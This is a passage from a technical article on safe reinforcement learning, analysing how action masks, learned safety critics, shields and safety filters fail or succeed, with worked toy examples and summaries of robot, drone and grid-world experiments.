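This can go wrong if there is a slippery rock near the bank. Each time the agent visits the rock, it has a 4 per cent chance of falling in. After a safe visit it is back on the bank, where it can visit the rock again or walk home without risk. The unmasked policy chooses the rock nine times out of ten. The threshold ε is 0.1, and there is no discount.

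If the mask permits the rock, the agent will usually go back several times, and the risk of choosing the rock is about 0.29. That is above ε, so the mask should block it. But if the mask blocks the rock, an agent that went there once would then have to walk home. The risk is then only 0.04, so the mask should permit it. Neither choice is consistent with the risk that results from it. With a discount of 0.9 the contradiction remains (0.16 against 0.036), but at 0.7 both risks are below ε and the contradiction disappears.

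Because of this contradiction, a neural network's estimate would probably swing around ε or settle close to it during training, and the mask would open and close as the estimate moved. The unmasked targets in SQRL's experiments avoid this feedback loop. For the rock, they give a stable estimate of 0.29, which keeps the mask closed.

The mask can also fail at the rock when the policy changes and the critic doesn't. Suppose the agent first practises a task in which the rock is useless and chooses it one time in ten. A correct critic then gives the rock a risk of about 0.044, and the mask permits it. The new task rewards each visit, so the agent learns to go fifty times in a row. The mask permits every visit, but the chance of a fall over all fifty is about 87 per cent. The critic's estimate for one visit was low because it was based on a policy that rarely went back to the rock. This is a counterexample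 to the argument Srinivasan and colleagues make in their appendix, that a separately trained policy will, under the mask, be "at least as safe as the safety-critic's actor".

### When the estimate is too high

The river example again has ε = 0.1, no discount and a correct risk estimate of 0.115 for the bridge. This time, the critic also wrongly gives the harmless detour a risk of 0.12. Such an error could easily come from early training, for example if an almost random policy wandered off the path into the water on 12 of the first 100 trips along the detour.

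If the agent can stand still, which is harmless, standing still is the only action the mask allows. The agent waits until time runs out, and in an episode of 30 steps it ends with −30 points instead of 1. The mask does not take points into account, and a count of falls would be zero.

More time doesn't help either. If the critic averaged its records, twenty uneventful trips along the detour would lower the estimate to 12 in 120, or 0.10, and the mask would allow the detour. But the mask blocks even the first trip, so the agent collects more data about waiting and none about the detour. The overestimate persists unless the network generalises from similar states or somebody lets the agent try the detour without a mask.

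Agents do get stuck this way in practice, though not always because of an overestimate. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rival methods often lower their costs by staying in safe but unproductive regions and never finishing the task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. With no filter, the arm spilled the sweets in 62 per cent of trials and succeeded in 38 per cent. They then added a filter that switches to a cautious safety policy whenever the learned safety value of the proposed action is too low. The spills stopped, but the bag stayed on the table in 62 per cent of trials, and the success rate was still 38 per cent.

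Nakamura and colleagues also tried a filter that used the same learned values but executed the permitted action most similar to the proposal. Again there were no spills, and the arm succeeded in 80 per cent of trials. Much of the stalling therefore came from the first filter's fallback, which is what it did after rejecting an action. Diagnosing a stalled agent requires checking the fallback as well as the learned values.

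Suppose the agent at the river cannot wait. Neither route passes, so the mask is empty and the fallback picks the route with the lower estimated risk. The estimates are 0.115 for the bridge and 0.12 for the detour, so the agent crosses the bridge and falls in 11.5 per cent of its trips. With a correct estimate for the detour, it would never have fallen. The overestimate has made the agent less safe, even though most people would regard overestimating a risk as erring on the side of caution.

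No value of ε leads this agent to take the safe route. If the threshold is tightened to 0.05 or 0.01, the mask is still empty and the fallback makes the same choice. Between 0.115 and 0.12, the mask permits only the bridge. Above 0.12, it permits both routes, and an agent that maximises return still chooses the bridge.

A critic that keeps learning can at least correct this error, though the agent may have to fall first. One or two falls could raise the critic's estimate for the bridge above 0.12. The fallback would then switch to the detour, and the agent would collect data showing that the detour is harmless.

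### When the estimate is too low

Suppose the policy proposes 100 candidate actions, each with a true risk of 0.3, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. An action passes the threshold ε = 0.1 only if its estimate is at least two standard deviations too low, which happens to about 2.3 per cent of them. The chance that at least one of the 100 passes is therefore 1 − 0.977^100, or about 90 per cent. With ten candidates it is about 21 per cent. Drawing more candidates also makes an empty mask less likely when permitted actions are rare, so the designer has to balance the risk of an empty mask against the risk of letting an unsafe action through.

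Neural networks tend to make similar errors for similar actions, so the errors on 100 candidates in one state are not independent. The candidates may nearly all pass or nearly all fail. The probability that at least one unsafe action passes the mask in any one state is then well below 90 per cent, but an agent visits many states, and training can reward the policy for reaching those where the mask is wrong.

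Suppose there are 1,000 places with a shortcut, each with a true risk of 0.3 and a higher reward than the safe route. With the same errors, the mask blocks about 977 shortcuts and admits about 23. The agent gets no reward from blocked shortcuts, but each time it survives an admitted one, the policy becomes more likely to choose that action again. Training therefore gradually steers the agent towards the 23. The critic's average error is zero across all the shortcuts, but its average estimate for the ones the agent uses is about 0.06, a fifth of the true risk. This can happen without the agent having any information about the critic, as long as it is trained to seek reward and risky actions tend to bring more of it.

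Falls can correct such errors, and at a risk of 0.3 the agent is likely to fall soon. But this only works if the critic is still being trained, and SQRL's fine-tuning pseudocode doesn't update it.

The fallback selects underestimates even more directly, because it always picks the action with the lowest estimated risk. If ten actions all have a true risk of 0.3, the lowest of their ten estimates averages about 0.15. With 100 actions, it averages about 0.05, so the chosen action looks nearly risk-free.

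The same selection can distort the critic's training. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even if the critic's errors average zero, they average below zero on the actions a policy picks for their low estimates. Bootstrapping then uses these low values as targets for earlier states, where the bias can build up. They tested a version of SAC with an adjustable penalty for costs, running each policy for 100 episodes to find its true discounted cost. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agent often broke its limit.

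Gao, Ding and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025), using 1,000 episodes per policy and two other algorithms. One of these, constrained policy optimization, was also a baseline for SQRL. In several environments, the critics' estimates stayed well below the true costs throughout training. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), Li and Kooij still list biased cost estimates among the reasons methods that learn from stored data exceed their limits.

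These three studies use critics that add up costs, and they limit the policy's average cost instead of masking actions. The bias arises when the policy moves towards actions with low estimates, and SQRL's safety term pushes the policy that way whenever the multiplier is positive. SQRL's estimates should therefore err in the same direction, but not necessarily by the same amount. Using unmasked actions in the targets pushes SQRL's estimates the other way, and which effect is stronger will depend on the task.

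One remedy is to overestimate risk on purpose, as *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proposes. Gao and colleagues want to do this only near known dangers. Their agent stores unsafe states it has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them, which raises the estimates there and leaves the agent free to explore elsewhere. In the river example, this would raise the estimate for the bridge, but also for any stretch of the detour where the agent once wandered off and fell in, so the method depends heavily on how it measures resemblance.

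### How accurate learned critics are

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, tested a critic trained with SQRL's objective on three manipulation tasks. In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three or carry a square nut to a peg. A real arm had to plug in a USB connector. They recorded how many failed attempts the critic missed and how often it flagged safe ones, first in familiar conditions and then after a change, such as a different camera image or a new cable layout.

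| Task | Missed failures, familiar | Missed failures, changed | False alarms, familiar | False alarms, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 23% | 39% | 7% | 29% |
| Nut | 77% | 62% | 19% | 41% |
| USB connector | 42% | 49% | 19% | 35% |

After the change, false alarms became much more common in all three tasks, and missed failures rose in two of them. In a new situation, the critic may therefore block the detour and leave the bridge open at the same time. Raising or lowering ε would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. For the nut, the critic was hardly better than guessing even in familiar conditions.

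Shithil and Liu built this critic to compare with their own, so it may not be the best that SQRL's objective can achieve. In three-hour training sessions with the USB connector, a standard learner without a filter caused about 56 unsafe events, while an agent that switched to a recovery policy when this critic's risk estimate was too high caused about 35. Their own system used the same recovery policy but also switched when its critic had too little evidence for an estimate, and it caused about 15. When it switched on estimated risk alone, it caused 32. On this task, at least, most of its advantage over the comparison critic came from detecting unreliable estimates.

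A critic can fail outside its training data even when the robot and the task stay the same. In a test with the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues trained one critic only on the actions of the cautious safety policy, which might never grasp the bag. When this critic had to judge a deliberately unsafe lift, the filter moved the arm erratically, and the arm spilled sweets in 20 per cent of trials. A critic also trained on the task policy's actions did better. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) found a related weakness by removing random trajectories from the training data. The remaining data was mostly safe, and filters that did not account for their own uncertainty became much less reliable.

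A mask needs accurate numbers as well as a correct ranking. Estimates of 0.11 for the detour and 0.25 for the bridge rank the two correctly, but at ε = 0.1 the mask blocks both. Wu and colleagues make the same point about cost estimates compared with an absolute limit. Shithil and Liu tested an ensemble, a group of critics trained separately, that ranked well but gave inaccurate numbers. On the familiar USB task, it scored 0.88 for discrimination, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and observed frequency, was 0.38. With an error that large, a threshold of 0.1 is almost meaningless.

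*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) reports that, in systems that steer from camera images, uncalibrated predictors were usually overconfident when they put the probability of safety above one half. A mask relies on these same predictions when it allows an action. Recalibrating the predictors on recorded outcomes consistently reduced the error, even over long horizons. But a masked agent records no outcomes for actions it never takes, so recalibration can correct the risk estimate for the open bridge but not for the blocked detour.

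## Masks computed from a known model: what masking does when the risks are right

Errors in the critic are only one possible reason a masked agent stalls or falls. Even with exact risk estimates, the mask changes which actions the agent tries and what it learns from them. In some problems, the risk can be computed from existing knowledge instead of learned from falls. The rules of a game determine which moves are legal, a map with known slip probabilities determines the chance of landing in lava, and a drone's battery level determines whether it can still fly home. Researchers can use masks computed from such knowledge to study the effects of masking separately from errors in the critic.

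### How a policy learns under a mask

A policy network usually gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. To forbid an action, the programmer replaces its logit with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. The action's probability becomes practically zero, and the division rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. For the robot on the wet floor, this gives the same probabilities as the formula for the mask, 0.25 for standing still and 0.75 for a short step.

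Policy-gradient methods then adjust the logits after each action. In the simplest version, the logit of the chosen action changes by the return times one minus its probability, and every other logit changes by the return times minus its own probability. Suppose the robot takes a short step and earns a return of 1:

| Action | Change without a mask | Change with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | −0.10 | −0.25 |
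| Short step | +0.70 | +0.25 |
| Long step | −0.40 | 0 |
| Jump | −0.20 | 0 |

The zeros appear because the mask replaces the network's logits for the long step and the jump with a constant, so changing those logits has no effect on what the robot does. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that the result is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, as the policy gradient theorem requires.

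The robot therefore learns nothing directly about long steps in this state. The logits for those steps may still change, because the network uses the same weights for many actions and states.

A programmer can easily mask the choice of action but mistakenly compute the update from the original probabilities. Suppose standing still and the short step both earn a return of 1, so there is no reason to change the policy. The correct updates average zero, but the faulty ones average +0.15 for standing still, +0.45 for the short step, −0.40 for the long step and −0.20 for the jump. Huang and Ontañón tested this faulty version too. It earned high returns, but the policy changed far more from one update to the next, and on their largest map it needed 49 per cent of the training time to solve the task, against 18 per cent with correct masking.

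Q-learning needs a different adjustment. It estimates the return of each action (not the risk, as the safety critic's Q does), and its training target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Krasowski and colleagues point out that under a mask, the best next action should be chosen only from the permitted ones. Suppose the best permitted action has an estimated value of 2 and a forbidden one has an estimated value of 5. With a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9, the correct target is 2.8, but taking the maximum over all actions gives 5.5. The agent never takes the forbidden action, so experience can't correct the 5 if it is wrong, and the inflated target also raises the estimates for earlier states.

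### Masks and penalties as illegal moves multiply

An alternative to masking is to let the agent make illegal moves and subtract points for them. Huang and Ontañón compared the two in a simplified strategy game, where a worker earns a point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it to base. For every action, the agent must pick the cell of the unit it wants to command. Usually only two cells contain a unit it can command, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest.

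The mask removed invalid units and attack targets from the choice, though it still let some other illegal moves through. The agents without a mask lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each illegal action. Every agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over four runs:

| Map | Usable cells | Return, best penalty | Return, mask | Return, mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
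| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.0% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

Agents with the mask found their first reward within about 250 to 400 steps on every map, while agents trained with penalties took between 2,000 and 17,000 steps and earned hardly any reward afterwards on the three larger maps. A penalty can teach the agent only about moves it has already tried, and nearly all of these were illegal. On the smallest map, agents with a penalty of 0.01 solved the task, whereas agents with a penalty of 1 had stopped choosing invalid units by the end of training but earned no reward in their last ten episodes.

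In this experiment the mask helped exploration a great deal, but the conditions suited it, since more than 99 per cent of the cells on the largest map were useless. Most robots have a much larger share of acceptable actions, so the mask's advantage over a penalty is probably smaller for them.

### Taking the mask off

Engineers may want to drop the mask after training, for instance because the model behind it is too slow to run on the robot. Huang and Ontañón tested this, and the last column of the table gives their results. The agents kept some useful behaviour, and on the larger maps they still earned far more than agents trained with penalties. But in an episode of at most 200 steps, they also picked an invalid unit about 64 times on the smallest map and 165 times on the 16 × 16 map.

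The zero gradient explains this. Training never directly lowered the logits of the masked actions, so some were still high when the mask was removed. An illegal choice in the game only wastes a turn, but a robot that takes a masked jump on a wet floor may break the first time. A low failure rate under a mask is therefore weak evidence of how safe the policy would be without it. SQRL's extra safety term should help, though only with the average risk.

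Adding a safety filter after training can also make the system oscillate. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites control studies in which this happened because the policy didn't account for the filter and kept proposing unsafe actions that the filter overrode. The paper recommends using the same filter in training and deployment.

### A shield computed from the map

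Illegal moves are a simple case because the rules forbid them. When chance is involved, the designer needs probabilities and a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute the probabilities for small grid worlds based on MiniGrid, a popular library of test environments. Their software translates the grid into a formal model and passes it to a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The software does this once, before training.

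The risk of an action is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_min(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and p_min(s′) is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from there. For the first step onto the bridge in the river example, if the agent cannot turn back, this gives 0.04 · 1 + 0.96 · 0.078, or about 0.115. The shield then works like the mask in SQRL, with a threshold ε (written δ in the paper) and the lowest-risk actions as the fallback.

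In one of the two test environments, the agent crosses slippery tiles near lava, and with probability 0.1 it slips north or south, depending on the tile. It gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with a shield at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and without a shield, with five runs for each setting. With either threshold, the agents earned high rewards early in training and fell in only a few times. Without a shield, the agents eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in until the end of training.

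The thresholds act as a minimum distance from the lava. In a simplified version, the agent falls in after one slip from the nearest row (probability 0.1), two consecutive slips from the next (0.01), and three from the one after that (0.001). A threshold of 0.01 would keep the agent out of the nearest row, and 0.001 would keep it out of the next one as well.

Falls still occur when the risks are exact because both thresholds allow some risk at every step, and small risks add up, as they did on the endless bridge. An agent that takes a 1 per cent risk on each of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of falling. The shield's figure for each action assumes the safest possible behaviour from then on, so it leaves out the risks that the agent may choose to take later.

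A threshold of 0 avoids this accumulation. Each permitted action then leads only to states from which the agent can stay safe with certainty, and each of those states has at least one action with zero risk. If the agent starts in such a state, the mask always permits at least one action.

Pranger and Könighofer used a threshold of 0 in their other environment, where the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the opponent. The unshielded agent earned little reward throughout, and the opponent kept catching it. Pranger and Könighofer deliberately overestimated the risk by computing it as if the opponent always made the worst possible move for the agent, although the opponent was designed to follow a fixed patrol route. The agent could still reach the goal here, but in a narrow corridor the same assumption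 could block the only route.

### How far ahead the mask must look

The shield's risks can cover everything that might happen later, or only a fixed number of steps. *Learning to Recharge* (Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this matters for a simulated drone that has to photograph areas of a map. The drone cannot photograph them all on one charge, so it has to return to a landing zone to recharge. It crashes if it enters a no-fly zone or runs out of power in the air.

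They compared three masks, each stricter than the one before, and trained three agents with each:

| Mask | What it forbids | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Commands that make no sense, such as flying east while landed | 10–20% throughout training |
| Immediate | Also any move into a no-fly zone | About 5–10% at the end |
| Invariant | Also any move after which the battery cannot get the drone back | None |

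The immediate mask rules out every kind of crash except an empty battery, so its remaining crashes must come from drones that flew too far. Suppose a drone has power for 10 more steps and needs 9 to return and land. If it flies one cell further out, it has 9 steps of power left and needs 10. The crash is now certain, but the drone will fly normally for another 9 steps, and the immediate mask blocks none of them. The invariant mask blocks the move outwards. It needs only a table of the number of steps from each cell to the nearest landing zone, which the software calculates from the map.

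A full battery lasts 100 steps. A drone that flies straight out passes the point of no return after about 50 steps and crashes about 50 steps later. A mask based on a discounted critic would therefore have to detect a crash at least 50 steps away, which requires a safety discount of about 0.955 when ε is 0.1. With SQRL's default discount of 0.7, the mask would start blocking actions only when about six steps of power remained, more than 40 steps too late, even if the critic were perfectly accurate.

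The stricter masks also improved performance. With the invariant mask, the drones learned the task early and reliably. With the immediate mask, they solved 90 to 95 per cent of tasks by the end of training, and with the valid mask they solved none. Of the three agents without a mask, two never took off, and the third flew out, covered what it could and did not return.

The agent lost 5 points for a crash and 0.02 for each step, so 250 steps of flight were as bad as a crash. An agent that hadn't yet learned to finish the job could fly for well over 1,000 steps before time ran out. When Theile and colleagues gave later rewards nearly full weight, crashing early became the better choice for agents without the invariant mask. They therefore kept the discount factor at 0.99 for the comparison, which limited the total penalty for all future steps to 2 points.

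Even a mask with no errors didn't prevent every stall. In a separate test on the maps used in training, drones with the invariant mask solved 99.9 per cent of tasks when they sampled their actions from the policy, but 95.5 per cent when they always took the most probable one. Some of the latter flew out, covered nothing new, recharged and ended up in exactly the same state as before, so they repeated the flight for ever. Theile and colleagues attribute these loops to recharging. Adding a record of recently visited cells to the drone's observations raised the success rate of the deterministic drones to 98.9 per cent. So an agent going round in circles under a mask is not proof that its risk estimates are too high.

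### When a safety filter costs nothing

Masked agents earned more than unmasked ones in the drone and grid experiments. But in the river example, a threshold of 0.1 lowered the return from 5.97 to 1, and several earlier papers reported that hard safety limits reduce performance. Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not keep an agent from eventually matching the return of the best policy that never fails.

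Their theorem concerns the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever with certainty. An action is safe if every state it could lead to, however improbable, belongs to this set. A perfect filter meets two conditions:

- whatever the agent proposes, the filter executes a safe action;
- if the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The second condition makes the filter permissive. A filter that kept a car stationary forever would meet the first condition but not the second.

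The proof compares two equations for the best achievable return V(s), where γ is the ordinary discount on rewards. An agent that knows the safe actions and chooses only among them has

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

An agent that may propose anything, but whose proposals pass through the filter φ, has

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

where s′ now follows from the filtered action. The filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and the agent can obtain any safe action simply by proposing it. Both agents are therefore choosing from exactly the same set, and the two maxima are equal. Since γ is less than 1 and rewards are bounded, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal too. A mask leads to the same result more directly, because its agent chooses among the safe actions in the first place.

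For the agent, the filter is part of the environment. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments therefore also converges in the filtered one, as long as its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes.

The theorem guarantees only the best return among policies that never fail. Every step on the bridge carries a 4 per cent chance of falling, so a perfect filter forbids the bridge, and the best remaining policy takes the detour and earns 1 point. The comparison ignores the 4.97 points lost by avoiding the bridge, because it leaves out all policies that sometimes fall. On the wet floor the theorem may not apply at all. If the robot has a 1 per cent risk of slipping even when it stands still, no state is certain to be safe, and the set on which the proof depends is empty.

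A learned critic can violate the first condition by underestimating a risk and letting an unsafe action through. It can also overestimate a risk and block a safe action, as happened with the agent that gave the harmless detour a risk of 0.12. That violates the second condition, so the guarantee about the return no longer holds. The proof also assumes that the filter stays the same, but the mask changes during training if the critic keeps learning.

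The argument still holds if overestimated risks make the filter block some safe actions, as long as it executes only safe ones and allows every action taken by at least one optimal safe policy. If there were a second harmless detour, 15 steps long, overestimating its risk would not change the best return, but overestimating the risk of the 9-step detour would.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and driving fast round a circle inside square walls. They first trained a cautious fallback policy and a safety critic that scores how far the car can stay from obstacles, then used these to build two filters. One applied a cut-off to the critic's score, which they chose by trying several values. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, for up to 100 steps. It accepted the action only if the car slowed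 almost to a stop without hitting anything, since a car at rest is safe in these tasks.

The agent committed no violations with the simulation check in five runs on either task. With the learned score it committed some, but fewer than two baselines, ordinary SAC and constrained policy optimization. Both filters used the same fallback policy, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the critic's errors on safety. Final returns matched or exceeded those of the baselines. On the circle, the agent learned faster and reached a higher return with the simulation check than with the learned score or SAC, probably because the fastest laps bring the car close to the walls and the filter kept it from wasting time on collisions.

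These results support the theorem but do not fully test it. The simulation check rejects any action from which this fallback policy cannot stop the car, even if a better policy could, so the check may not be permissive in the strict sense. The returns of SAC and constrained policy optimization also may not be the best a safe policy could achieve.

### Masking, replacement and projection with the same safe set

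Even when the safe actions are known, the designer has to decide how to enforce them. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, action replacement and projection on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. They computed a set of safe states from the equations of motion and used it for all three methods. They ran each method with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds per algorithm.

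All three versions prevented every violation, while the unprotected agents still had some after their learning had settled. On the quadrotor, action replacement, which executed a random safe action whenever the agent proposed an unsafe one, earned the highest average reward. Replacement and projection both earned more when the agent also lost reward for each intervention, and they then exceeded the unprotected agents' average.

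For continuous motor commands, the benchmark behind this 2022 result used a very simple mask, so the result may not show that masking in general is a poor choice. The mask squeezes the whole range of commands into a smaller range with the same centre. Suppose commands run from −1 to 1, and everything from −0.2 upwards is safe. The largest safe range centred on 0 runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so the mask excludes two thirds of the safe commands, including full power (a command of 1). Replacement and projection would have left that command unchanged.

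This mask is not permissive, in the terms that Oh and colleagues introduced three years later. Replacement and projection are permissive relative to the computed safe set, so they have the same best achievable return, and any gap between them after finite training comes from how quickly and steadily the agents learn. Masking's lower reward could come from the lost commands, the learning process or both, and the benchmark average doesn't separate these causes.

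Other comparisons that Krasowski and colleagues review also show no clearly best method. In one study of autonomous driving, agents with masking learned slightly faster than agents with projection. In another, a masked agent reached its goal less often than one with projection, but the masked agent had only three actions to choose from, while the other agent could use the full continuous range.

### Where exact masks run out

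The drone's mask takes little computation because the drone's safety depends on little more than its position and battery. Pranger and Könighofer similarly keep only the features of the environment that affect safety, but their software still has to list every remaining state, which restricts their method to small problems. For continuous systems, Oh and colleagues put the limit of the exact method at about six state variables. Their simulated car has 40 or 72 observed values, depending on the task, so they learned the safety scores and the fallback policy, and used a simulator to check the proposed actions.

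A walking robot has many joints, and whether it falls depends on how they all move together, so a small table like the drone's cannot represent its safety. A simulator can check the robot's actions, but only as accurately as it models the floor.

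## Conservative safety critics: raising the estimates where data are thin

When no model of the floor is accurate enough, the robot has to rely on a learned critic, which lets unsafe actions through when it underestimates their risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues proposed the first systematic remedy in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, at about the same time as SQRL. They train the critic to overestimate risk, mostly for actions that the policy favours but has seldom tried.

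### An extra term in the loss

Training an ordinary safety critic minimises half the average squared gap between Q(s, a) and its bootstrapped target y over the replay buffer D. This loss constrains the critic's estimates only for actions in the buffer. If the policy favours an action that the buffer rarely contains, the network extrapolates that action's risk from similar actions, and the estimate may be too low.

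One way to raise such guesses is to subtract α · E_π[Q(s, a)] from the loss, where E_π is the average over the actions that the current policy proposes and α sets the strength of the push. A higher estimate for these actions then makes the loss smaller. On its own, this would also inflate the estimates for actions with plenty of data, so the method adds α · E_D[Q(s, a)], the average estimate for the recorded actions. The full loss is

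L = ½ · E_D[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ] + α · ( E_D[Q(s, a)] − E_π[Q(s, a)] )

The extra term comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed set of recorded data, which two of Bharadhwaj's co-authors had helped develop. An agent that can't try actions out should distrust high reward estimates for unfamiliar ones, so conservative Q-learning lowers them. For risk, the agent should instead distrust low estimates, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the term's sign to raise them.

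For a critic that stores a separate number for each action, the minimum is easy to find by hand. Let β(a | s) be the share of action a among the recorded actions in state s. The part of the loss that depends on Q(s, a) is then ½ · β · (Q − y)² + α · (β − π) · Q. Holding the target fixed and setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = y + α · ( π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1 )

The critic's risk estimate for an action goes up if the policy proposes the action more often than it appears in the data, and down if the policy proposes it less often. If the action doesn't appear in the data at all, the squared error no longer limits the estimate, which rises to the cap of 1 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues impose. Although the estimates for some actions can fall, the average shift over the policy's proposals is never negative.

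### Short steps and long steps

Suppose the robot on the wet floor has recorded 90 short steps and 10 long ones in some state, and its policy has begun to propose long steps 30 per cent of the time. By luck, few of the recorded long steps ended in a fall, so their target is too low. With α = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Action | Share of data | Share of proposals | True risk | Plain estimate | Conservative estimate |
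|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short step | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.049 |
| Long step | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the plain critic allows the long step and the conservative critic blocks it. The conservative critic's estimate for the short step has dropped slightly below the true risk, but its average estimate over the policy's proposals has risen from 0.066 to 0.088, close to the true average of 0.087.

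The conservative critic would have blocked the long step even if its true risk had been 0.08, because the extra term depends only on how often the action occurs. The mask can then raise the estimate further, because blocked long steps become rarer in the buffer. If their share drops to 5 per cent while the policy still proposes them 30 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to 0.33.

The estimate can also fall. If the policy learns to propose long steps only 2 per cent of the time while they still make up 10 per cent of the buffer, the estimate for long steps drops to 0.04 and the mask permits them again.

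A neural network's estimates match this arithmetic only roughly, because the network shares weights between similar actions and each update moves the estimates only part of the way. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used α = 0.5 but found almost the same performance with 0.05 and 5, even though going from 0.05 to 5 would multiply every shift in the table by a hundred.

### A threshold from a failure budget

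In SQRL, the designer picks ε directly. Here the designer picks a failure budget, χ, which is the largest acceptable probability of failing in an episode. The algorithm then computes

ε = (1 − γ_safe) · (χ − f)

where f is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. The difference χ − f is the unspent part of the budget, and the factor 1 − γ_safe spreads it over the steps. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set γ_safe to 0.99, which corresponds to about 100 steps, so a small extra risk taken on every step adds up to about 100 times as much. With a budget of 0.05 and 2 failures in the last 100 episodes, 0.03 is left and ε is 0.0003.

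That threshold is more than 300 times stricter than SQRL's default. The derivation only requires a limit on how much riskier an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. The mask compares the action's whole risk with ε, which is a much harder test. If the agent fails in 2 per cent of its episodes, typically 200 steps after the start, the discounted risk at the start is about 0.0027, nine times the threshold. Even with an exact critic, the mask would reject the typical first action, and with a conservative critic it will tend to do so by a wider margin.

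The risk threshold ε is zero or negative once the failure rate f reaches the budget χ. It is also zero in the first round, because the algorithm starts with f equal to χ. If the budget is 0, ε can never be positive.

When an action fails the test, the agent draws another from its policy. After 100 failed draws, it falls back on the candidate with the lowest estimated risk. According to an appendix to the paper, without this limit the agent would keep drawing forever if the critic overestimated risk so much that no action passed.

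The thresholds above suggest that the mask often rejects every action, so that many actions come from the fallback, though Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't report how often. One passage describes taking all 100 draws and then picking the action with the lowest estimate, even when several pass. If the agent does this, ε doesn't affect which action it takes. The budget would still affect training through a Lagrangian penalty on the policy, similar to SQRL's.

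The fallback picks the candidate with the lowest estimate, so a downward shift can make it choose a dangerous action. In the example where the policy proposes long steps 2 per cent of the time, their estimate is 0.04, compared with 0.064 for short steps. A sample of 100 candidates contains at least one long step with probability 87 per cent, and the fallback then picks it. The agent would therefore take long steps on most visits to this state, even though its policy now rarely proposes them. The target should rise fairly soon, but only after long steps have made the robot fall.

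### The bound on failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on P_new, the probability that the agent fails in an episode after a policy update. With probability at least 1 − ω,

P_new ≤ χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ_safe) + √(2δ) · γ_safe · A_max / (1 − γ_safe)²

The sampling error ζ arises because the algorithm estimates the previous failure rate from a limited number of samples, N. The error is at most a constant times √log(1/ω) / N, so it shrinks as N grows.

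Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates extra risk. This overestimate lowers the bound, which is the theoretical argument for a conservative critic.

The last term accounts for the change in the policy. An updated policy takes the robot to different states, where the old risk estimates may no longer apply. The algorithm keeps each update small by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones, to δ. A_max (written ε_C in the paper) is the new policy's average extra risk in the state where that average is highest.

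With the paper's settings, γ_safe = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term equals about 1,400 · A_max. Even if A_max is only 0.02, the term is 28, which is useless as an upper bound on a probability. To cancel it, Δ has to exceed 14 · A_max, or 0.28, and overestimates of that size would leave the mask with no allowed actions in almost every state. The proof allows for an A_max of 2, in which case Δ would have to exceed 28, which is impossible for a critic whose estimates lie between 0 and 1. Smaller updates would help, but even with A_max at 0.02, reducing the term to 0.05 without any overestimation would require a δ about 300,000 times smaller than the one in the experiments. The theorem shows whether each quantity pushes the failure rate up or down, but it doesn't guarantee a useful limit for the robots that Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained.

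The proof also assumes that every executed action has passed the test, and the fallback breaks this assumption. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate, but say it held for most of training in their experiments.

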